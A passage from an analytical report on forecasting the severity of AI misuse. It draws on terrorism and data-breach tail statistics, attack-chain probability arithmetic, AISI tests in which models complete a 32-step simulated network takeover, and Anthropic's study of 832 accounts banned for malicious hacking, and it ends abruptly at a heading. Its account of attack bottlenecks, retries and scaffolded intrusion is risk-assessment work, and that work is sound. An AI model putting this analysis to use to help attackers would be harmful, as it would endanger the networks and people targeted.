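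Other curves fit the data as well as a power law. One was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. It can look much like a power law across the range of the data but eventually falls off faster. Using a log-normal, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a 9/11-sized attack at 11%. A third curve, the stretched exponential, gave 19%. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, but the later test did not show which of the three curves fit best. The headline range of 11 to 35% therefore covers the best estimates from different models. The intervals around those estimates run from 6 to 67%, and a second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave 53%.

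All of these estimates are far above 1%, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would have called the attack an outlier. That is good support for using smaller attacks to estimate the chance of larger ones, but the main estimates used the death tolls only of attacks that killed at least 10 people, which were less than a tenth of deadly attacks. Including smaller death tolls can distort the estimate. In a simpler calculation, Clauset and Woodard applied an α of 2.4 to all attacks with at least one death. The curve implied that 4% of attacks would kill 10 or more people, but 7.5% actually did. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack was 18%, compared with 32% when the same calculation started at 10 deaths.

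If AI misuse is similar, we will learn little about billion-dollar attacks from the sizes of thousands of $2,000 frauds. Losses in the tens of millions would be much more informative, but the public record contains very few.

The number of attacks matters too, since each one is another chance of a catastrophe. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4 to 12% chance if there were 400. They assume that the share of severe attacks stays the same when the total changes. This held from 1998 to 2007, when the share of deadly attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8%, even as the total rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006.

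The 2007 paper, by contrast, found that smaller attacks had multiplied while attacks in the tail were about as frequent as before. The two papers defined the tail differently: one used a fixed threshold of 10 deaths, and the other used a threshold that rose in recent years. So even with forty years of data, whether a surge in small attacks came with a surge in large ones depends partly on the threshold chosen.

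### Sensitivity to the exponent

Suppose 1,000 attacks each kill at least 10 people. With α at 2.4, the chance that a given attack kills 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the thousand does so is 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^1000, or about 32%. With α at 2.6, that chance falls to about 12%.

| α | Attacks expected to kill 100 or more | Attacks expected to kill 2,749 or more | Chance of at least one that large |
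|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 63 | 1.2 | 69% |
| 2.4 | 40 | 0.4 | 32% |
| 2.6 | 25 | 0.1 | 12% |

The three rows differ by a factor of two or three in the number of attacks that kill at least 100, and by a factor of nearly ten in the expected number of attacks on the scale of 9/11. An error that hardly matters in the middle of the distribution becomes very large in the tail, which is the part we care about.

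Newman gives the standard error of α as roughly (α−1)/√n, where n is the number of events above xmin. With 1,000 attacks the error is about 0.04, small enough to tell the rows of the table apart. With 50 attacks it is about 0.2, so all three rows would fall within one standard error of an estimate of 2.4. Any estimate for AI misuse would start with about 50 events or fewer.

The formula also assumes that the power law is the right curve. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, a comment in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They generated artificial data for which they knew the true chance of a catastrophe, then ran Clauset and Woodard's method on it. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times in ten. The method's intervals did so about that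 often in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the data came from a curve that approaches a power law only at large sizes, and the method tended to make the tail too heavy.

### Data breaches

Cyber harm may have an even heavier tail. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's personal details each data breach exposed. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), their data covered 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Maillart and Sornette found that the probability of a breach exceeding a given size fell as a power of that size, with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. This exponent is α−1 in the formula above, so α is about 1.7. Businesses, universities, government bodies and hospitals all showed the same pattern.

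With a power-law exponent of 1.7, average breach size never stabilizes, because a few giant breaches dominate the total. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the cumulative number of exposed identities then grows faster than linearly with time, in proportion to t^(1/0.7). If we watch for twice as long, we should expect about 2.7 times as many exposed identities, even if breaches keep happening at the same rate. An unchanged process would therefore still produce record totals.

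Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest fitted log-normal distributions to breach sizes instead. This choice can matter a great deal. In the 9/11 estimates, replacing a power law with a log-normal cut the estimate from 30% to 11%, and it was not possible to tell from the data which was right.

Exposed identities are also an imperfect measure of damage. A breach that exposes ten times as many people may not cost ten times as much, so the breach exponent needs to be checked against actual losses before it is applied to money. The expected share of frauds that cause mass harm depends heavily on the exponent. If losses from AI-assisted fraud had an α of 1.7, as breaches do, about one in 13 frauds at least as large as the $25 million Arup fraud would reach the $1 billion threshold for mass harm. If α were 2.4, as it is for terrorism, about one in 175 would. Neither figure is a forecast, because both exponents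 come from other kinds of harm.

### Where the extrapolation can fail

A fitted curve describes the period its data came from. White (2013), in another *Discussion* of the 9/11 estimate, illustrates this with assassinations of American presidents. There had been none by 1864, so a forecaster who relied only on history would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 using those forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one. Clauset and Woodard themselves say their assumption of a stable process is unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes.

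Under a simple model from the 2007 paper, AI could change the exponent. In the model, a plot becomes deadlier the longer attackers work on it, but a longer plot also gives the state more time to stop it. Suppose the potential death toll doubles every month and half of all plots fail every month (both numbers are invented). The chance of an attack killing at least a given number of people then halves each time that number doubles, which is a power law with an α of 2. If AI lets plotters triple the potential death toll each month and half of all plots still fail, α falls to about 1.6, and a curve fitted to earlier attacks would badly underestimate the chance of a very large one.

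This model was proposed as a toy. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) also describes a competing explanation, in which attackers gather in cells that merge and break up. A few cells grow very large, and larger cells are assumed to carry out deadlier attacks. Under this explanation, AI would matter most if it let a small cell carry out an attack that would otherwise take a large one. Under either explanation, if AI changed the process that produces attacks, past data would mislead us even if the old curve had fitted them perfectly.

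A second difficulty is that one curve may combine several kinds of attacker. In his *Discussion*, Gill (2013) objects that the terrorism data mix different eras, since home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply while attacks elsewhere increased. He compares four sets of terrorism data and finds their shapes too different for a single type of tail. Clauset and Woodard's own results for rich countries show how much this can matter. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack in those countries was 3% when they fitted all deadly attacks there, but 23% when they fitted only those with at least 10 deaths.

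Combining different weapons in one curve is more troubling for AI misuse. Clauset and colleagues found that explosives and guns accounted for 87% of the attacks that killed or injured anyone, so the combined curve mostly describes bombings and shootings. Chemical and biological weapons, which worry people most, accounted for 0.2%. They had the heaviest tail of any weapon type, with an α of 1.5 for total casualties, but that estimate rests on 19 attacks. The largest was the sarin attack in Tokyo, and the researchers thought its casualty figure was too high. Clauset and Woodard later put the historical chance of a 9/11-sized chemical or biological attack at 2%, with an interval from zero to 9%. A combined curve for AI misuse would likewise mostly describe scams.

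Clauset and Woodard can reply to this kind of objection that the power law still holds when they divide the attacks by weapon, period or country. But the exponents differ between groups, and the table above shows the effect of a difference of 0.2. Another of the six comments notes that 9/11 looks more like an outlier when compared with attacks of its own type. The hijacked aircraft fall under "other or unknown" weapons, where the estimated chance of an attack that large was only 6%, with an interval that starts at zero.

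Physical limits can make a power law overestimate the largest events. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) notes that such a law may hold only up to some large cut-off. A breach cannot expose more people than the organisation has on file, and Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible breach grows with the size of the organisation, so the cut-off can rise. Criminals who break into a software supplier to reach its 200 customers, as the ShinyHunters affiliate did, in effect raise the cut-off. With α at 1.7, a cut-off ten times higher roughly doubles the average loss, even if typical breaches stay the same size.

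The opposite error comes from what the physicist Didier Sornette calls "dragon kings", extremely large events that fall outside the distribution of the rest because a different mechanism produced them. His examples include Paris, which is much bigger than we would expect from the sizes of other French cities, because France concentrated its government there. A contagious pathogen could be a dragon king among attacks. Unlike a bomb, an infection keeps doing damage after the attackers have finished, so even a long record of bombings would not show how far it could spread.

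Statistics can help to identify a dragon king only after it has happened. Clauset and Woodard tested such identification by planting one outlier, with a true probability of one in a thousand, in artificial data. Given a few hundred other events for comparison, their method correctly estimated how improbable the outlier was.

### The Lucretius problem

The Roman poet Lucretius observed that people assume the largest thing they have seen is the largest that exists. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and argues that this tendency makes the risks of advanced AI especially hard to estimate.

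A power law partly avoids the problem because it gives a probability to events larger than any on record. Clauset and Woodard tested this using only attacks from before 1998, most of them international. They estimated a 48% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11 over the forty years they studied. An analyst in 1998 could therefore have estimated that such a death toll was quite likely, without having seen anything close to it.

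A severity curve fitted to past attacks estimates only their size and gives no information about a kind of attack that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Historical losses cover only the first group. They point out that regulators usually know what can go wrong with a new drug, such as liver damage, and need to find out how often it will. With advanced AI, even the list of possible harms is incomplete.

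Their remedy is to have one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and to repeat the exercise regularly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate the losses because the scenario specifies details such as the amount of caesium and the wind speed.

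The proposal would let forecasters estimate the risk of attacks that have no entries in the record, which curve-fitting cannot do. These estimates would be much harder to check. Clauset and Woodard could test their method on artificial data and on attacks from before 1998, while an underwriter's estimate for an unprecedented biological attack would rest on judgement until one happened. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to curb both excessive fear and complacency, since a frightening idea may look less likely once someone has to spell out each stage. That is plausible for attacks with many difficult steps, though a vivid story can also make people overestimate a risk.

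### The severity of AI incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, is an obvious source of data on the severity distribution of AI misuse. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses an export from 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents, 567 of which the tracker attributes to malicious actors. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, including physical, financial and infrastructure harm. It rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, so each incident has 30 ratings.

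The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by some unspecified amount. They therefore cannot be used to estimate α, which requires knowing how many times larger each event is than xmin. The ratings superficially resemble a heavy tail because, for direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

Severity ratings alone can't determine how heavy the tail is, because the exponent depends on how much money each level represents. Suppose that each level of the scale has one-fifth as many incidents at or above it as the level below. If each level represents ten times more money than the last, α is about 1.7, and the average loss is infinite. If each level represents three times more money, the same ratings give an α of about 2.5, and the average is finite. A loss at least as large as the Arup fraud would have about an 8% chance of reaching $1 billion with the first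 exponent and about a 0.5% chance with the second. The scale also can't distinguish between the most severe incidents, since a 5 covers everything from the least serious incident that qualifies to the worst imaginable.

Giudici and colleagues recognise the limits of the scale and use measures that need only the order of the ratings. One measures how far each type of harm extends towards the higher levels, and harm from malicious content scores highest for direct harm. Another measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Environmental and infrastructure harms score highest on this measure, but their direct ratings are heavily concentrated at the bottom of the scale, and the researchers caution that a high score does not mean greater severity.

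A usable estimate would need the deaths, injuries and dollar losses from each incident, with deliberate misuse separated from accidents and fraud separated from sabotage. Missing reports of small frauds would barely affect the estimate, because the fit would ignore most small events, but missing figures for middle-sized incidents would be much more serious. For example, Anthropic's account of the GTG-2002 extortion campaign gives the ransom demands but not what the 17 victims paid or lost, so the estimate could not include one of the best-documented cases of AI misuse.

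## Gradual escalation and thresholds

A severity curve fitted to past incidents is a reliable guide to future ones only if the process behind them stays the same. AI models keep improving, so we also need to know how their improvement changes the worst harm an attacker can do.

### Two shapes of severity

Under steady escalation, each equal gain in the capability of the best available model multiplies the harm a given attacker could achieve by roughly the same factor. If each generation of models lets a gang steal twice as much as the last, someone who has watched three generations can make a fair guess about the fourth. Under a threshold effect, the achievable harm barely changes for several generations and then rises steeply within one.

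The graph shows what attackers could do, which incident records can understate because they cover only what attackers did. Some attackers, like the extortionist behind GTG-2002, could have done worse.

Steady improvement in models can produce a threshold effect, a jump in harm, because an attack takes many steps and usually needs all of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen fairly steady progress in models' hacking skills over several years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models had reached apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete tasks that usually take ten years' experience in 2025.

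### The arithmetic of an attack chain

If the steps of an attack are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An attack that requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 3% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, a nineteenfold increase from less than a doubling at each step. Longer attacks are even more sensitive to the success rate per step. With 32 steps, raising that rate from 90% to 98% raises the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 52%.

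Measuring the individual steps would give warning of that kind of rise. A rise is harder to foresee when a single step holds the chain back. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth only 1%, the chain succeeds 0.7% of the time, and perfecting the other four would only bring it to 1%. If the fifth step instead succeeds 50% of the time and the others stay at 90%, the chain succeeds 33% of the time.

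Suppose a small fraud needs only the four easy steps, while a much larger attack also needs the hard one.

| | Four shared steps | Hard step | Fraud succeeds | Large attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early models | 50% each | 1% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Better models | 90% each | 1% | 66% | 0.7% |
| Hard step eased | 90% each | 50% | 66% | 33% |

As the shared steps improve, both success rates rise about tenfold, so the growth in fraud provides some information about the larger attack. But the larger attack still fails about 150 times for each success, so hardly anyone would notice the change. When the hard step gets easier, the larger attack becomes fifty times more likely to succeed, while fraud's success rate doesn't change. A forecaster who relied on fraud would warn too early and then miss the larger increase.

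The result also depends on what an attacker gains from an unfinished chain of steps. An intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already have data to sell. The Yemeni rocket builders, whose test seems to have failed, had no working weapon despite the steps they had completed. As attackers improve, we should therefore expect medium-sized incidents from data theft and extortion, and far fewer from attacks that do no harm until the last step.

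Anterola and colleagues describe a biological attack as a series of steps, some of which are bottlenecks. AI has helped most with planning, which depends mainly on information. Obtaining materials, turning an agent into a weapon and releasing it depend more on physical work and practical skill, so large gains in planning may barely change the chance of a complete attack. They warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already easing these bottlenecks, which they see as temporary protection that needs monitoring.

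### Dependent steps, retries and other routes

In practice, steps are rarely independent. Anterola and colleagues point out that the product is still exact if each probability is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The error comes from multiplying probabilities that were measured separately for each step.

Suppose half of all attackers are experts who succeed at 90% of steps, and half are beginners who succeed at 10%. The average success rate for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages for a five-step attack gives 3%. But the experts complete all five steps 59% of the time and the beginners almost never do, so the overall rate is about 30%. Multiplying the averages gives only about a tenth of the true rate because it ignores that the attacker's skill affects every step. A general-purpose model could have a similar effect, since the same improvement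 may help with all the steps.

Success at one step can also make a later one easier. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the example of an intruder who finds a way to move between machines and can then reuse it. A clumsy early step may instead alert the defenders and make every later step harder.

Retries matter even more. If each try at a step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, 69 tries give a 50% chance. In the five-step example, 69 tries at the stuck step raise the chain's success rate from 0.7% to 33%, the same increase a much better model would give. Attackers can also repeat the whole chain on different targets. At 0.7% per target, attacking 100 unconnected targets gives nearly an even chance of getting through to at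 least one.

Software makes some attempts very easy to repeat. The Russian group GTG-20006 had agents rewrite and retest its malware until nothing detected it. Other attempts are hard or impossible to repeat, since a failed rocket test uses up a rocket and a failed poisoning may bring the police. Repetition doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a missing piece of knowledge.

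An attacker may also have several ways past an obstacle. If phishing works 10% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 19% of the time. Treating the two as one step with a 10% chance would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

Retries and alternative routes tend to smooth out thresholds in hacking, because attackers with more money or patience can get past a hard step before weaker ones do. Physical attacks offer fewer easy retries, so simply multiplying each step's chance of success probably describes them better. In that model, the overall chance of success jumps suddenly when a blocked step becomes possible.

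### A 32-step test

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, to test how models get through a long attack chain. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Models made partial progress for well over a year before any finished. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps with a tenth of the budget later models got, and that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

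The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, though Anterola and colleagues give OpenAI's own figure as 2 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The version tested in April had failed it, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure didn't test its skill with industrial equipment.

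Ten attempts are too few to draw much from the difference between zero and three successes. A model that could finish 20% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about once in nine sets. The rise from zero to six successes in ten is much harder to attribute to luck, and it took about three months from the release of Opus 4.6 in February.

The averages also suggest that some steps are much harder than others. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would finish about a fifth of the time. It finished none of its ten attempts, although that would happen by chance about one time in twelve even if the steps were equally hard. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for much of its higher average. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not far beyond Opus 4.6. There seems to be a hard stretch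 in the middle, and when the newer model got past it, it went on to finish. Anterola and colleagues report that the test's designers found two bottlenecks, moving between machines and getting data out.

Spending more also improves a model's results. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. The point at which a model can complete the attack therefore depends on how much someone will pay, and a well-funded group would reach it before a poor one.

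Anterola and colleagues propose that the first full completion trigger stronger safeguards, since no model had achieved one before 2026. Their rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the exact method they name, however, a single success meets this requirement no matter how many attempts fail. A developer that ran more tests would therefore reach the trigger sooner, which is why they want the number of attempts and the token budget fixed in advance.

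The completions are good evidence that a capability can go from absent to fairly reliable within months, but much weaker evidence about harm. The simulated networks are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with access and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Taking over one small company's network would also cause far less than a billion dollars of damage.

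AISI's shorter tasks show a similar acceleration. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its test can do little more to settle this, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. That result can show that the trend has continued, but not how far above it Mythos Preview is.

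### Does the choice of metric create the jump?

In 2022 several groups reported "emergent abilities", tasks at which small language models failed almost completely and larger ones abruptly succeeded. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

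Schaeffer and his co-authors use the same arithmetic as the attack chain. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, and only fully correct answers count, it scores 3%. A larger model that gets 90% of digits right scores 59%. With partial credit for each digit, the same improvement looks gradual. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models with partial credit, the sharp jumps turned into smooth improvement.

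The 32-step test fits this account well. Opus 4.6 never completed all the steps, while the first Mythos Preview did so in 30% of attempts. On average they completed 16 and 22 steps respectively, and earlier models' averages had been climbing towards those numbers since 2024. Anyone who followed the average would have known that full completions were getting closer, though not exactly when they would happen.

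Partial credit suits some attacks better than others. It makes some sense for data theft, where an intruder who gets halfway may still steal something. But an attack that releases nothing until the final step does no harm if the attacker completes only four of its five steps. An all-or-nothing score is the right measure for that kind of attack, because giving partial credit for incomplete attempts would not make the jump in deaths any smoother.

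Partial credit can also hide the most important change. In the five-step attack with its stuck step at 1%, if better models raise the other four steps from 50% to 90%, the average step score rises from 40% to 72%, but the attack's chance of success stays below 1%. If the stuck step then rises to 50%, the average rises only ten more points, to 82%, but the attack's chance of success rises to 33%. To get a useful warning, we would have to know which step is stuck and measure it separately.

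The metric argument does apply to the legal definition of mass harm. If one attack injures 45 people and the next injures 55, the count of mass-harm attacks goes from zero to one, although the number of injuries has risen by less than a quarter. The first attack to meet that definition would not by itself be evidence of a threshold effect. We would need to know how far it exceeded the worst previous attack, and whether the number of attacks had grown enough to make a new record likely anyway.

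### The 832 banned accounts

Capability tests don't show what misusers ask models to do. Anthropic has the largest published dataset on such requests. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched summaries of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hundreds of attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. This produced 13,873 observations.

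They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- *Threat* (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user meant harm, their technical skill, what Anthropic knew about them from other intelligence, and their efforts to avoid detection.
- *Vulnerability* (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm requested, and the interface. Coding agents and direct programming access earn the most points because they can automate actions.
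- *Impact* (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most accounts had a low score in the first half and a medium score in the second. Users asked somewhat less often for malware and phishing, and more often for tasks such as listing the user accounts on a network they had already entered. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves, so users were not simply asking for more kinds of help.

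Most misuse still took place before the break-in. Two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement distinguished high-scoring accounts better than any other technique.

After removing the points for skill, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27, so skill and number of techniques each account for less than a tenth of the variation. If that is right, anyone who looks only for expert hackers, or for users who try many methods, will miss many of the accounts that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

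GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, is the clearest example. It received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's higher score to the group's scaffolding, which let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next with little human input.

This fits the arithmetic of attack chains. A user who asks for help with thirty separate techniques may be unable to combine them, yet would have the same technique count as a user who can. Scaffolding that combines them could therefore cause a threshold effect without any change in the model. However, the evidence for this is one case, and the published parts of the score include no separate mark for orchestration. The case involved a skilled state group that had broken into government networks, so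 it would have scored highly on intent, skill and impact even without orchestration.

The rise from 33% to 56% deserves caution. Anthropic chose the accounts because it knew enough about them to list their techniques, so they do not represent all misusers. They also can't show whether the number of misusers is growing, although Guru and colleagues say it is. Anthropic got better at detection during the year, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If its investigators became better at spotting work inside victims' networks, the average score would rise even if users behaved as before. Claude graded the users' technical skill, and removing that grade left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged. That is reassuring about the grade but not about the rest of the score, which Anthropic also designed and assigned. Verizon included some of the results in its yearly report on data breaches, but the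 data came from Anthropic.

The headline figure is also a share above a cut-off, so it has the weakness that Schaeffer and his co-authors criticized. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to move the share from 33% to 56%. That is a real shift, but "the share of riskier users nearly doubled" makes it sound much more dramatic.

Most importantly for severity, a high score means that an account is worrying, but not necessarily that it did much harm. Guru and colleagues add the three parts together because multiplying them would give zero to a user who wrote working malware but had no known victim, and they want to catch such users early. As a result, an account with full marks for threat and vulnerability but none for impact would score 70 out of 100, and they acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.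 The score also doesn't measure uplift, since it includes no estimate of what the same person could have done without Claude. The study is decent evidence that misusers moved gradually towards more hands-on intrusion, which is consistent with steady escalation, but it doesn't show whether the damage per attack rose.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Some researchers try to calculate harm directly from test results. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage and the sabotage of large infrastructure. Each model uses the same formula for expected harm as Anterola and colleagues, but splits the yearly attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. They calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the success probabilities of the tactics it requires, because all of them must work. *A Methodology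 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure.

Benchmark scores link the risk estimates to AI capability. An earlier experiment, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for a single step of an attack. Cybersecurity experts considered the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop working malware. Repeating this with harder tasks gives a curve that relates benchmark score to probability. Murray and colleagues extended the method to whole attacks and added BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Nine experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and language models playing the part of experts made them for the others.

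In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI, and it rose significantly again for a model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, in different proportions for different attacks. The increase in damage per success matters here because Anterola and colleagues hold that quantity fixed, and Anthropic's investigators thought the potential payoff of each campaign had hardly changed. If AI lets the same criminals attack larger and better-defended companies, severity would rise gradually with the size of the victims.

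Risk models of this kind could in principle reveal a threshold before anyone crosses it, because they show which step holds an attack back and what would happen if that step got easier. In practice, they are weakest at this. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as attempts and damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts predicted less risk than the human experts and were more confident, and this gap also widened with difficulty. So the estimates are least reliable for AI models more capable than any the experts had seen. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

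The structure of the models adds further uncertainty. Each tactic either fully succeeds or fails, and the experts give a single probability to cover all uses of a tactic in an attack. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimates are based on skill with puzzles and software flaws. The models also include only economic harm, although Murray and colleagues note that attacks on infrastructure could kill people.

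Using numbers from one kind of attack to model another can hide the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues took their step probabilities for a network takeover from the ransomware scenario, where AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code. In AISI's test, however, the bottlenecks were moving between machines and getting data out. When Anterola and colleagues tried a plausible range of probabilities for those two steps, the chance of completing the whole chain varied from 5% to 12%. For that reason, they left this figure out of their harm totals.

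Their totals also show that a large estimate of expected harm can be almost irrelevant to mass harm. They calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber damage a year, using assumptions they describe as illustrative. About 73% of it would come from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, in a great many incidents, each far too small to count as a catastrophe.

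Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a possible accident into smaller failures and estimated the chance of each. Engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can do the same for general-purpose AI, and attackers look for routes that the analysts left out. Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario-based approach with a proposal built on Bayesian networks, which let the probability of a later step depend on earlier events and can be updated with new evidence. They think the two have complementary strengths and leave open which should become standard. Bayesian networks can represent dependencies between steps that simpler models miss, but large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

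The benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench. By mid-2026 the best score had reached about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark. Once models solve nearly every task, further progress no longer changes the score or a risk estimate that depends on it.

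## Intent: who commits small harms and who would commit large ones

Capability limits how much harm an attacker can do, but many attackers, like the extortionist behind GTG-2002, do far less harm than they could because they have other goals. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about mass killing from cases of fraud.

### The motive objection

Fraudsters want money. The Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles needed its users to keep paying and not notice the deception. A massacre would have earned it nothing and attracted the police. Spies want secrets, and a spy who causes a disaster loses access and may start a war. If AI improves their tools, we should expect fraudsters to steal more money and spies to steal more secrets, but there is no reason to expect either to turn to nerve gas. On this view, counting fraudsters does not help us estimate the number of would-be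 mass killers.

The objection that fraudsters and mass killers are different people with different aims is strongest against the idea that fraud is a step towards mass killing. It also weakens the idea that both are draws from one distribution. It weakens much less the idea that fraud is a symptom of gaps in a model's safeguards, since killers can use the same gaps, though a fraudster's success is no evidence that any killer is trying to.

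The two groups overlap a little, because terrorists need money too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think-tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that many extremist organisations need money more urgently than exotic weapons. They expect AI to help these organisations with phishing, forged documents and fake charities. Some small frauds will therefore pay for violence, but a count of scams would not show which ones, because a terrorist's fake charity looks much like a criminal's.

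### The skilled and the willing

The main argument for expecting AI to make mass killing more likely doesn't depend on fraudsters changing their aims. Holden Karnofsky gives a version of it in an appendix to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argues that someone with the right expertise could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials. Few people have that expertise, and even fewer also want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photos of the work. If an AI model could do the same, every would-be mass killer with access to it would have an expert adviser.

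This would be a threshold effect that small incidents don't reveal. People who would carry out mass-harm attacks may already exist, but they rarely appear in incident records because they can't get started.

Karnofsky thought that the best models of 2024 probably could not play this role. He suggested, as a tripwire, a model that gives someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, working with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a chance of success above about 10%. He also accepted that tight controls on materials might keep such weapons out of reach even for people with expert advice. His argument therefore depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, whether lack of skill is what stops them, and whether AI can supply it.

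### How many people would try

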